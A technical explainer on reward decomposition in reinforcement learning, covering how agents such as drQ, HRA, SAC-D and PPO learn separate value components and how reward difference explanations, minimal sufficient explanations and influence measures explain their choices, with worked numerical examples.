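The proof avoids this problem by considering only the updates after the greedy action has stopped changing. The composite values converge regardless of how the component values behave. In the gold and treasure task, the true composite values are 5 for treasure, 4.5 for waiting and 4 for gold. Once all three estimates stay within 0.25 of these values, treasure always has the highest estimate. From then on, a′ never changes, drQ evaluates one fixed policy, and each component's update is a contraction whose fixed point is the correct component value.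 Juozapaitis and colleagues show that this stage begins after a finite number of updates.

Laroche and colleagues had earlier proposed the same rule as "empathic planning" and proved that it reaches the optimal policy if every component forecast receives the full state, but their proof covers only the sum of the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of the component returns converges when the policy is fixed. For an agent that keeps switching to the greedy action, they prove convergence only for the expected total return.

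The argument also requires a gap between the values of the best action and the next best. Suppose the treasure were worth 4, the same as the gold. Taking either would be optimal, and waiting would be worth 3.6, but that 3.6 would be all gold or all treasure depending on which the agent took next. Small errors in the estimates could keep switching the greedy action, and the component estimates would have no single value to converge to. Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026) state a similar condition in *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes*, which studies the returns that several actions would have produced under the same random events. Their proof assumes that only one policy is optimal. For averages and correlations, they can relax this to allow ties, provided that all ways of breaking a tie lead to the same result.

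Exact ties are rare outside invented examples, but near-ties are common and can cause the same problem. If the two best actions differ in value by 0.02, the composite estimates must be accurate to within 0.01 before the components are sure to settle. A neural network may never reach that accuracy, and its component forecasts for earlier states would then mix the consequences of both actions, even though the composite value looked right. A designer who suspects this can freeze the trained policy and continue training only the component forecasts, which fixes the next action in each state and prevents the switching.

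### From tables to neural networks

Realistic tasks need a network in place of the table. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapt the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that stores the agent's experiences in a *replay memory* and trains on random batches of them. It also keeps two copies of the network. Training changes one copy, with parameters θ, at every update. The other copy, with parameters θ′, supplies the targets and changes only periodically, when it receives the current values of θ. This stops the targets from shifting with every update. In the version with components, called drDQN, the loss for component c on a batch of k experiences is

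```
L(θ_c) = Σ_{i=1..k} ( y_{c,i} − Q_c(s_i,a_i; θ_c) )²

y_{c,i} = r_{c,i}                               if the episode ends at s′_i
y_{c,i} = r_{c,i} + γ Q_c(s′_i, a⁺_i; θ′_c)     otherwise

a⁺_i = the action b with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′_i, b; θ′_c)
```

Each component can have its own network, or the components can share the early layers and have separate outputs, usually called *heads*. The only difference from DQN is that a⁺ comes from the sum over all heads. An easy mistake in code is to apply the standard DQN loss to each head separately, which implements HRA instead.

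The deep version of drSARSA replaces a⁺ with an action drawn from the current ε-greedy policy. It can't use the action the agent took next, because many experiences in the replay memory come from earlier versions of the policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as the traditional approach of updating only along the agent's current path.

The convergence theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others, so the evidence for the deep versions is experimental. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The agents trained with drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently, while the HRA agent's policy kept getting worse. In Cliffworld, where they could calculate the exact component values, the estimates from drDQN and deep drSARSA were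 also nearly correct.

### What HRA achieved

HRA did poorly in these tests despite its success in Ms. Pac-Man. In that game, each forecast needed only a small part of the screen as input because it made no assumptions about the other objects. Under drQ, the next action depends on all the objects, so a forecast with the smaller set of inputs lacks some of the information that determines what the agent will do and can only learn an average.

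Van Seijen and colleagues first tested the idea on a 10×10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode placed fruits at five of them, and the agent earned 1 point for each fruit. The researchers compared HRA with DQN on the same network, which had a hidden layer of 250 units and ten heads, one for each location. They computed DQN's training error on the sum of the heads and HRA's on each head separately. HRA learned much faster. When they limited each head's input to the agent's position and that head's fruit, HRA improved further, while DQN did worse than it had with the full network. The advantage therefore came from the separate targets, not just from a network designed for the task.

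HRA achieved its best results on this task with a different target, which replaced the maximum over next actions with a plain average. Each head therefore learned the value of moving at random after the first step, instead of assuming its own best action. All the heads describe the same random policy, so their values add up correctly. In the gold and treasure task, waiting would be worth 1.71 in gold and 2.14 in treasure under this policy. The total of 3.86 is below 5, so an agent that acts greedily on these values takes the treasure.

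The Ms. Pac-Man agent also used this kind of forecast. For each place in the maze, it learned a number between 0 and 1 that reflected how soon a randomly moving player would get there. It then multiplied this number by the points for whatever object was there. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, beating the human score. When games began at random points taken from human play, it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for a human and 2,251 for the best earlier method. Van Seijen and colleagues trained it on about 150 million frames of the game. They trained the established method they compared it with on 800 million.

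These scores are impressive, but the component values behind them would make a misleading explanation. The ghost entry for a left turn predicts what would happen if Ms. Pac-Man turned left and then moved at random. Random movement is more likely to run her into a nearby ghost than play that tries to avoid it, so the chart would overstate the danger. Laroche and colleagues observe that an agent with such values would not cross a bridge, because random steps on a bridge are likely to end in a fall.

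Some of the Ms. Pac-Man heads did not forecast rewards. One added a random number between 0 and 20 to each action during the first 50 steps, so that no two games started alike. Another added a bonus for actions that the agent had seldom tried. In a final experiment, the researchers included a head that recorded any sequence of moves that cleared a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, this head gave the next recorded move a value high enough to override the other heads. The agent reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, in fewer than 3,000 games. A chart with a column for this head would correctly show why the agent made the move, but its number would not be a forecast.

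Laroche and colleagues compared all these targets in Pac-Boy, a simpler maze game with two randomly moving ghosts and up to 75 fruits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent trained with HRA's rule went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made it play almost perfectly. The agent with random-policy values avoided ghosts so strongly that it rarely finished the fruit. The agent with drQ's rule played nearly as well as the best HRA agent, even with the higher discount factor. When the researchers added random errors to the rewards, the drQ agent outscored the HRA agent despite receiving noise with 100 times the variance.

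In these Pac-Boy tests, each forecast used only Pac-Boy's position and whether that forecast's fruit was still there, so drQ's rule was not guaranteed to converge. Laroche and colleagues never saw it fail to converge, but they measured the agents' scores, and a high score doesn't establish that the component values are right. For explanation, giving every forecast the full state is safer, though it slows learning.

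### SAC-D and continuous actions

drQ finds the greedy action by comparing the composite values of all available actions, which is impossible when an action can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. *Actor-critic* methods instead use two kinds of network. The *actor* outputs an action, or a probability distribution over actions, and the *critic* estimates Q-values. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values.

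MacGlashan and colleagues give a three-step recipe for adding reward components to an actor-critic method. The designer gives the critic one output per component, trains each output on that component's reward with the method's usual rule, and sums the outputs before each actor update. They apply the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for robot control, and call the result SAC-D.

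SAC-D samples the next action a′ from the actor's current distribution and uses the same sample for every component. The component values therefore all describe a single policy, as in drSARSA, and that policy includes the actor's randomness. When MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated their agents, they removed the randomness and used the middle of the distribution as the action, so the values describe a slightly different policy from the one that earned the reported scores. The difference should be small for a nearly deterministic actor, and larger where a small random error has serious consequences, such as at the edge of a pit.

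Three features of SAC needed special treatment.

SAC adds an *entropy bonus* to the reward, which encourages the agent to vary its actions so that it doesn't settle on a poor policy too early. The bonus is −γτ log π(a′|s′), where τ sets its size, and it is larger when the actor assigns the drawn action a lower probability. SAC-D treats this bonus as another reward component with its own forecast. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, so implementers must restore it or give the component a weight of −1.) Without this forecast, the others would not add up to the quantity that the actor was trained to maximise. But once the randomness is switched off, the agent no longer collects the bonus, and the forecast only reflects an incentive from training.

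SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the target, because an actor tends to drift towards actions that a critic overrates. SAC-D compares the critics' totals and takes every component from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic forecasts 10 for progress and −4 for crashes, a total of 6, and the other forecasts 8 and −1, a total of 7. SAC-D uses 10 and −4. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would give 8 and −4, a total of 4, which is lower than either critic's estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues found that taking separate minimums made agents perform worse. SAC-D's method is also better for explanation, because the components all come from one critic's forecast.

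The last feature is that the components share a network, so all their errors adjust the same hidden layers. An adjustment that improves the crash forecast can make the progress forecast worse, and a component with very large errors can dominate the updates. One version of SAC-D therefore uses conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an existing technique for networks that learn several tasks at once. Each CAGrad update stays close to the average of the components' separate adjustments and, within that limit, maximizes the improvement for the component that benefits least. MacGlashan and colleagues found that CAGrad tended to give smaller weights to components with larger errors. This keeps training stable, but the network may be slow to correct its least accurate forecasts.

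MacGlashan and colleagues compared four methods: ordinary SAC, a naive version that took the lower estimate for each component, SAC-D, and SAC-D with CAGrad. They trained each method ten times in each of eight simulated environments whose rewards were already made of separate terms: Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker, and five other robot simulations. Across all environments, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, though its results varied more. The naive version was clearly worse. In the harder walker environment, which adds obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad beat SAC by a wide margin. The researchers don't claim to know why, but suggest that learning several value estimates may sometimes help the network form useful features.

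SAC-D without CAGrad did about as well as SAC in most environments, but failed badly in Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. Even an untrained Ant robot seldom ends an episode by failing, so the replay memory contained few examples of failure. When a failure does end an episode, the future value of every component drops to zero. Suppose SAC-D's critic had predicted 60 for forward progress and −40 for the penalty for moving the joints. Its squared errors would be 3,600 and 1,600, while an ordinary critic that predicted the total of 20 would have a squared error of 400. MacGlashan and colleagues think that such large errors destabilised training, and that SAC suffered less because its positive and negative terms partly cancelled. When they tested this by removing the failure condition from Ant, both methods performed better and the difference between them became much smaller.

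The Ant result illustrates a general risk with component values. Their errors can cancel when summed, so an agent can estimate the composite value accurately while its estimates of progress and cost are far off. Readers can't detect these errors from the benchmark scores, which only measure how much reward the agents collected.

Keeping the components separate also takes more computing time. On the harder walker task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. Most of the slowdown comes from an optimisation problem that CAGrad solves at every step. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for this, and a specialised solver could probably do it faster. For a designer who wants explanations, it seems reasonable to start with plain SAC-D and add CAGrad only if training becomes unstable.

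### When the algorithm has no Q-function

Many agents never learn Q-values. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most common methods, adjusts the actor according to the rewards that its actions actually led to. Its critic learns only a *state value* V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s when the policy chooses every action, including the next one. A designer can still divide this critic into components. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains a PPO critic with one head for each part of a robot's reward. After every step, it calculates for each component

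```
δ_c = r_c + γ V_c(s′) − V_c(s)
```

and combines these differences over several steps into an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The method uses the separate advantages in training. When two components would push the policy in opposing directions, it removes from the lower-priority push whatever works against the higher-priority one.

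The same numbers can describe a decision after its outcome is known. Suppose the racing car is in a state worth 8.0 in progress and −2.0 in crashes. It swerves, earns 0.4 in progress, and reaches a state worth 7.0 and −0.6. With γ = 0.9, the differences are 0.4 + 6.3 − 8.0 = −1.3 for progress and 0 − 0.54 + 2.0 = +1.46 for crashes. The swerve went worse than average for progress but better than average for avoiding crashes.

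This falls short of an explanation in two ways. The figures include luck, since they come from one outcome of one swerve. They also compare the swerve with the policy's usual behaviour in that state rather than with a specific alternative. If the policy always swerves there, the swerve is compared with itself, and the expected advantage is zero for every component. The method would therefore not explain the decisions that the agent makes most consistently.

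Comparing swerving with holding straight requires an estimate of what would follow from each. The component value of an action is the average of r_c + γV_c(s′) over its possible outcomes, so a program can estimate it with a simulator that can return to the same state, by trying each action many times from there and averaging the results. The program can also run the policy to the end of each episode and add up the rewards of each type, which removes the need for the critic. *TalkToAgent* uses simulation in a similar way. Another option is to freeze the policy and then train component Q-values for it from recorded experience, as long as the records include enough of the actions that the policy usually rejects.

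These methods yield correct component values if the simulator or the data are good enough, but the values are less closely tied to the agent's decision. An agent trained with drQ picks the action whose component values have the highest sum, whereas a PPO actor does not use this sum, so its chosen action may not have the highest one. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, and their measure of each component's influence on a decision also requires a Q-function. For a PPO agent, the component values show what its choice is likely to lead to, but they explain the choice only to the extent that training has made the actor favour actions with good consequences.

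Language models trained with PPO are in the same position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the model as the policy and each token it writes as an action, with a value head that often predicts future reward. That prediction includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. A designer could train separate heads for the penalty and for each kind of reward. Comparing two candidate tokens would be simpler than comparing two moves of a car, because writing a token has only one immediate result, the text with that token added. The program could append each candidate to the text and compare the component values. But this would rarely explain what people want to know, which is why the model took one approach to a question instead of another. That choice is usually spread over many tokens.

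## Computing why one action was preferred to another

Once an agent has learned its component values, a program can explain a choice by subtracting the rejected action's value from the chosen action's value for each component. Deciding which differences to show is harder, because a complete list can be too long to read and a shorter one can omit a drawback that the reader cares about. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a separate measure because the agent rejects infinitely many alternatives.

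### Reward difference explanations

The reward difference explanation (RDX) for actions a and b in state s has one entry for each component:

```
Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

Σ_c Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)
```

A positive entry is an advantage of a over b, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. The entries add up to the difference in composite value, so the agent prefers a exactly when their sum is positive. If the components carry weights, the program must multiply each entry by its weight w_c so that the entries still add up to this difference.

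Erwig and colleagues introduced the RDX because a chart of the component values was hard to use. In their fruit-gathering task, the chart made it fairly clear why the agent moved right instead of down, since moving right was expected to yield more of almost every fruit with less risk of lightning. It was much less clear why the agent moved right instead of up. They therefore subtracted one action's values from the other's and sorted the differences by size.

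Subtraction also prevents a common confusion between the size of a component and its effect on the choice. Suppose the racing car has a fourth component for finishing the race, worth 48.0 if it swerves and 47.9 if it holds straight. This would be the tallest bar in a chart of component values, yet it contributes only 0.1 to the preference for swerving. A large component value means the agent expects a lot of that reward, but it affects the choice only if it differs between the actions. In trained agents, the differences between actions can be tiny compared with the values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on Seaquest, the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state was worth about 15.

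Lu and colleagues give a small RDX from the Atari game Gopher. Their agent preferred moving left to moving left while firing, with a difference of +0.396 for gophers and −0.047 for the ground. They attribute the choice to the gopher component because its entry is the larger of the two. The conclusion is right, but comparing the entries this way is not reliable. If the entries were +0.1 and −0.5, the first would still be larger, but their sum would be negative and the agent would prefer the other action. The gopher component explains the choice here because its advantage of 0.396 exceeds the size of the ground component's disadvantage, 0.047, leaving a preference of 0.349.

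The method also extends to teams of agents. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, studied agents that adjust the encoding of virtual-reality streams on a wireless network. They write the team's value as a weighted sum over both agents and reward components, so an RDX could have a separate entry for each agent's share of each component. This works only if the team's value is such a sum. QMIX and QTRAN, two of the three algorithms the researchers adapted, can combine agents' values in more complicated ways, in which case the differences for individual agents need not sum to the difference for the team.

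### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX with twenty entries is hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a positive half and a negative half:

```
d    = Σ |Δ_c| over all c with Δ_c < 0                 the total disadvantage
MSX⁺ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

v    = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c               the just-insufficient advantage
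MSX⁻ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v
```

The positive half contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh every disadvantage. The negative half contains the fewest disadvantages that together exceed v, the total of the positive half without its smallest entry. These disadvantages show why every listed advantage is needed, since removing any one would leave the positive half too small to outweigh them. When several sets are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the one with the largest total.

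Suppose a self-driving car prefers the motorway to a back road, with these invented differences:

| | Speed | Comfort | Fuel | Safety | Wear | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway minus back road | +6 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −3 | +4 |

The total disadvantage d is 4 + 3 = 7. A program finds the positive half by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. Speed gives 6, which is not enough, but speed and comfort give 9, so the positive half is {speed, comfort}. Removing comfort, the smaller of the two, leaves 6, so v is 6. The program then adds disadvantages in the same way until their sum exceeds v. Safety gives only 4, but safety and wear give 7, so the negative half is {safety, wear}. The resulting explanation omits only fuel and reads: "The motorway is better for speed and comfort, which outweighs its disadvantages in safety and wear."

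This greedy procedure always finds a smallest set, because if the k largest advantages don't add up to enough, no other k advantages will.

Comfort is "necessary" only in the sense that speed alone would not be enough. Speed and fuel total 8, which also exceeds 7, so {speed, fuel} is an equally short explanation that only the tie-break rules out. If comfort made no difference between the roads, the car would still prefer the motorway by 1 point. An operator would therefore be mistaken to read the MSX as a list of indispensable reasons.

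The MSX can also make a close decision look clear-cut. In the racing car's original table, swerving had differences of −2.5 in progress, −0.8 in fuel and +3.5 in crashes. The crash advantage alone exceeds the total disadvantage, d, of 3.3, so the positive half has one entry and v is 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds 0, so the negative half contains only the larger one, progress. The MSX therefore shows 3.5 points for avoiding a crash and 2.5 points of lost progress, a gap of 1.0, although the actual preference is only 0.2. Juozapaitis and colleagues want the MSX to serve as a certificate for the preference, but readers can't verify the preference unless they also know d. Printing d and the composite difference beside the MSX would solve both problems.

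Erwig and colleagues tested how much the positive half shortens explanations. When their agent preferred right to up, four components had higher values for up, by a total of 0.20. Three fruits had higher values for right, by a total of 0.22, so those three were enough to explain the choice. When it preferred right to left, one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. The researchers then counted the reasons needed for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy. With nine components, the count could have reached eight, but it was one in the vast majority of cases.

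This is a good result for a task with nine components, though the task probably made it easier to achieve. Eight of the components stand for fruits in fixed places, and one step usually brings the agent closer to some fruits and further from others, so a single nearby fruit can easily account for most of the difference between two actions. When a car takes a different road, the rewards for speed, comfort and fuel may all change together, so explanations of its choices could be longer.

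### Merging and splitting components

The length of an MSX also depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the car's designer had combined speed and safety into one component called "driving", with a difference of 6 − 4 = +2. Or suppose the designer had divided speed into time saved at junctions and time saved on the open road, worth +3 each. The car would make the same choice for the same total reward, but the explanations would differ:

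| Components | d | Positive half | Negative half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | speed, comfort | safety, wear |
| Speed and safety merged | 3 | comfort, driving | none exceeds v; wear equals it |
| Speed split in two | 7 | junctions, open road, comfort | safety, wear |

The merged version is the most worrying because its explanation presents driving as an advantage and omits the danger, although the motorway is still 4 points worse for safety. Even the full RDX would not show this danger, just as the racing car's single crash column hid the barrier's added danger.

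Merging also reduces the total disadvantage from 7 to 3. Comfort alone only equals this, so the program must add another advantage to exceed it. Driving and fuel are both worth +2. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order, which is alphabetical for names, so the program picks driving. If the designer had named the merged component "travel", the explanation would have listed fuel instead.

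Splitting speed has a milder effect. The positive half grows from two entries to three, but two of them describe what used to be a single reason. An evaluator who judged explanations by their length would prefer the original version without justification.

Merging two components can never make the positive half of the explanation longer. If both are advantages, one entry can replace two. If one is an advantage and the other a disadvantage, merging removes the same amount from both sides of the comparison, or only from the disadvantages if the advantage was not in the set. A set of advantages that outweighed the disadvantages before the merge therefore still does, with the merged component replacing the old one where necessary. Merging everything into one component gives the shortest explanation, but it leaves the reader with only a single score.

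### Ties and close decisions

In the merged example, the formula for the negative half has no solution. Comfort and driving total 5, and removing driving leaves v = 3. The only disadvantage, wear, is also worth 3, so it does not exceed v. The program should list wear anyway, because comfort alone would only cancel it, which would not justify the choice.

The general remedy is to list all the disadvantages whenever their total equals v. Their total can never be less than v, because otherwise the greedy procedure would have stopped one step earlier. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" throughout the negative half looks simpler, but it would leave the explanation with no disadvantages whenever one advantage is sufficient, as with the racing car. In that case v is 0, so the empty set satisfies the new condition.

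Another special case is when the preferred action has no disadvantages. Then d is 0 and the formula still requires a total greater than 0, so the positive half would contain the largest advantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead stipulate that both halves are empty, meaning that one action is better in every respect. Erwig and colleagues also count this case as size zero. A program needs a separate rule for it, and its display should state that there are no disadvantages, since readers could mistake an empty chart for an error. The formula of Erwig and colleagues also needs a sign correction. It compares the advantages with the sum of the disadvantages, which is negative, instead of with the size of that sum, so the empty set would pass whenever there was any disadvantage.

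If two actions have exactly the same composite value, neither has an MSX, because the total advantages of each equal its total disadvantages. An action can also have many MSXs of the same length. For example, if it has 20 advantages of the same size and needs ten to outweigh its disadvantages, there are 184,756 possible positive halves. Choosing among them in lexicographic order at least makes the program return the same one every time.

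Near-ties between actions can keep component estimates from settling during training, and they also make explanations less reliable. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that errors that average out to zero can still put the wrong action first when the best two are close. The racing car's preference for swerving, 0.2, is calculated from six estimates, three for each action. Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The composite difference then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24. If the true preference is 0.2, the agent will rank the two actions wrongly about one time in five.

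*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that an agent loses little reward by confusing two actions whose values are very close, and that errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the gap between the actions' values. An explanation is more sensitive to small errors. If the estimated crash advantage fell from 3.5 to 3.2, the car would hold straight. Its expected reward would be almost the same, but its MSX would change from avoiding a crash to making progress and saving fuel.

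Small errors can also change the MSX without changing the choice. In the fruit task, three fruits together worth 0.22 outweighed losses of 0.20. If the estimated losses had been 0.23, the explanation would have needed a fourth fruit. To allow for such errors, a program could require the positive half to exceed d by more than the likely error, and label a decision as close when the composite difference is smaller than that error.

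*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examines how the greedy action changes while an agent trains, and finds that most changes are between actions with different outcomes. The changes became much less frequent under advantage learning, a method that artificially lowers the values of actions the agent ranks below the best. But advantage learning would be a poor way to stabilise an explanation, because part of each RDX entry would come from the artificial reduction instead of from any reward the agent expects to gain or lose.

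### A stricter standard of sufficiency

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation comes from automated planning, where a program has a complete model of the environment and can calculate the best policy without learning it. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to explain why an action was the best available, not just why it was better than one alternative. Their program calculates how often the best policy is expected to reach the situations that earn each reward, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each frequency λ_i by its reward r_i gives a term, and the terms add up to the value of the policy. Khan, Poupart and Black state the condition for a sufficient set of terms E most clearly in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*:

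```
Σ_{i in E} λ_i r_i + Σ_{j not in E} λ_j r_min  >  Q(s,b)     for every other action b
```

Here r_min is the lowest reward a term could have had. The program ranks the terms by λ_i(r_i − r_min), the amount gained by including each one, and adds them in that order until the inequality holds.

This standard is stricter than the MSX because the terms must justify the choice against every alternative, even under the worst-case assumption about everything left out. Erwig and colleagues note that an action may beat different alternatives for unrelated reasons, and the explanation must then include all of them. Their agent preferred right to up because of three fruits, but one fruit was enough to justify preferring right to left.

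The treatment of omitted terms can matter just as much. To adapt the rule to the racing car, suppose the fuel component could be as low as −3.0. Swerving has expected values of 7.0 in progress, −1.5 in fuel and −0.5 in crashes, for a total of 5.0. If the explanation omits fuel, the program counts it as −3.0 and the total drops to 3.5, which is below the 4.8 for holding straight, so the explanation must include fuel. If the worst possible value for fuel were −1.6, the total would be 4.9 and the explanation could omit it. The length of the explanation therefore depends on outcomes that the agent does not expect.

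Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the stricter rule's worst-case assumption because the agent bases its preference on the values it predicted. That is a good reason to use the predicted values when describing the agent's choice. But the stricter rule lets a reader who knows the worst case check that the listed terms are enough, whereas with an MSX the reader has to trust the program's figure for the total disadvantage.

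In practice, the stricter explanations were still short. Khan and colleagues generated them for two systems, one that recommends university courses and one that helps people with dementia wash their hands. Explanations for the course system needed one term in 134 starting states and two in the other 48, out of a possible four. Those for the handwashing system could use up to 19 terms, but across 382 states they averaged about three and never needed more than six. Closer decisions tended to need longer explanations. In the course system, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81 per cent when two were needed.

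In its basic form, this approach effectively gives every state its own reward component, which limits it to small problems. Erwig and colleagues attribute this limit to the approach as a whole, but Khan and colleagues also describe a version that groups all states with the same reward. Once the best policy and the second-best action were known, this version explained recommendations in the course problem, which has 117.4 million states, in about one second on a laptop.

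A sufficient set of terms may still be unhelpful once a program puts it into words. One explanation for recommending a pair of courses was that it was likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which was as high as any other action. The program described the frequency this way even when it was the highest, unless it was at least twice the next highest. A student would not learn from this explanation why the recommended courses were better than the others.

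### When the agent does not simply add

Every method so far relies on composite values that are sums. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) extended the MSX to agents that combine predictions in other ways. Its agent predicts features of its future, such as changes in speed or fuel use, and a second network turns these predictions into a Q-value. Integrated gradients, a technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs, then divides the difference between two actions' Q-values among the features. It moves in small steps from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way.

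Suppose an agent values each action by multiplying a forecast for speed by a forecast for staying in lane. The chosen action has a speed forecast of 0.9 and a lane forecast of 0.8, so its value is 0.72. The rejected action has forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4, so its value is 0.20. Along the straight line between them, the speed forecast averages 0.7 and the lane forecast averages 0.6. Speed's share of the difference in value is the 0.4 gap between the speed forecasts times the average lane forecast, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Lane-keeping's share is the 0.4 gap between the lane forecasts times the average speed forecast, or 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. These shares add up to the full difference of 0.52, so a program can compute a positive half from them as before.

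The straight line is only one possible path, and the choice of path changes how the credit is divided but not the total. If the speed forecast changed before the lane forecast, for example, speed would receive 0.16 and lane-keeping 0.36. When the components are added, each one's share is the same for every path, which is one reason to keep the reward additive where the task allows it.

In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues examined a state in which the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent chose the main engine. The prospect of a safe landing was a sufficient reason by itself to prefer the main engine to the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse. Velocity was the sufficient reason to prefer it to doing nothing. The right engine had almost the same value as the main engine, and the agent's slight preference for the main engine came from the distance to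 the pad and the landing position of the right leg. The researchers call this last preference more arbitrary, and a program should label such a result as close.

### Influence for continuous actions

A program can still calculate an RDX for a continuous action if someone names an alternative, such as steering five degrees further left. Often nobody has a particular alternative in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*, which is meant to show how much the action would change without that component. They begin with an ideal definition and simplify it twice:

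```
ideal      ‖ π*(s) − π*_{¬i}(s) ‖
one-step   ‖ argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_{¬i}(s,a) ‖
gradient   λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_{¬i}(s,ā) ‖

where Q_{¬i}(s,a) = Σ_{j≠i} w_j Q_j(s,a)
```

In the ideal version, π* is the best policy for the full reward and π*_{¬i} is the best policy for the reward without component i. The influence of component i in state s is the distance between the actions these two policies choose in that state. Calculating it requires training an additional agent for each component.

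The one-step version keeps the existing component values and finds the best action with and without component i. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that the agent will follow its old policy after this action.

With two discrete actions, the same idea means removing a component and checking whether the preference reverses. In the motorway example, removing speed changes the total from +4 to −2, so the car would take the back road. If any other component were removed, the car would still take the motorway. But if the designer splits speed into two parts worth +3 each, removing either part leaves +1, and removing any single component no longer reverses the choice. Like the MSX, this measure depends on how finely the designer divides the reward.

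MacGlashan and colleagues use the gradient version in practice. It starts from the action ā that the actor selects without randomness. The gradient ∇_a Q gives the direction in which a small change to the action would increase the composite value fastest, and the size of the increase. The step size λ is a number between 0 and 1. Because Q and Q_{¬i} differ only by w_i Q_i, the formula simplifies:

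```
λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_{¬i}(s,ā) ‖ = λ |w_i| ‖ ∇_a Q_i(s,ā) ‖
```

The gradient version multiplies component i's weight by how steeply the component changes near the chosen action. It correctly gives no influence to a component that is large but the same for every nearby action, since its slope is zero. But the other components cancel out of the formula, so it cannot directly show when they outweigh component i.

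This conflicts with the researchers' three-component illustration. They say the first component has little influence because a stronger second component outweighs it, and the third has little influence because its values are nearly uniform. The formula supports only the explanation for the third.

For example, suppose a car chooses a steering setting a, where 0 is straight ahead, 1 is a swerve and values above 1 are sharper swerves. Its component values are −a² for progress and −9(a − 1)² for crashes, both with a weight of 1. The progress value is highest at 0 and the crash value at 1, but the composite value is highest at 0.9, much closer to the swerve.

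| Component removed | New best action | One-step influence | Gradient influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.8λ |
| Crashes | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8λ |

Crashes matter nine times as much as progress to the chosen action in the one-step version, but the two matter equally in the gradient version. This is because their slopes must cancel at the peak of the composite value, however unequal the components are. If the 9 became 99, the best action would move to 0.99. Removing progress would then change the action by only 0.01, yet the gradient influence of progress would rise slightly, to 1.98λ.

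The same cancellation limits the *fractional influence*, which MacGlashan and colleagues calculate by dividing each component's influence by the total for all components. At a peak inside the range of possible actions, the weighted slopes sum to zero, so no slope can be larger than all the others combined, and no component's fractional influence can exceed one half. A higher figure means that the action is at the limit of its range or that the actor has not settled on the peak. In their illustration, the chosen action is near-optimal and the third component is almost flat, so the slopes of the other two should nearly cancel, giving them similar influences. The contrast they describe fits the one-step version better.

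Other components can still affect the gradient version indirectly, by determining which action the actor chooses. A component's slope will be small if its values level off far from its peak and stronger components keep the action in that flat region. In the steering example, the slope of progress grows with distance from its peak, so it is larger when other components outweigh progress. A low gradient influence is therefore good evidence that small changes to the action hardly affect a component's value, but not that the agent would act the same way without that component.

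A component's fractional influence also depends on the units of the actions. Suppose one component has a slope of 2 with respect to steering and another has a slope of 2 with respect to the throttle, so each has half the fractional influence. If the designer rescales steering so that the same turn covers twice as many units, the first slope falls to 1 and its share falls to a third. Scaling every action to the same range, such as −1 to 1, makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the designer still has to decide how much steering is equivalent to how much throttle.

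The gradient version takes little enough computation to run throughout training, and it relies on the critic only near actions that the agent takes. For explaining one important decision, the one-step version is closer to what readers are likely to mean by influence. If actions have only one or two dimensions, a program can remove each component in turn and search a grid for the new best action. However, the agent may have rarely tried that action, such as driving straight at an obstacle, and the critic's forecasts are likely to be least accurate for such actions.

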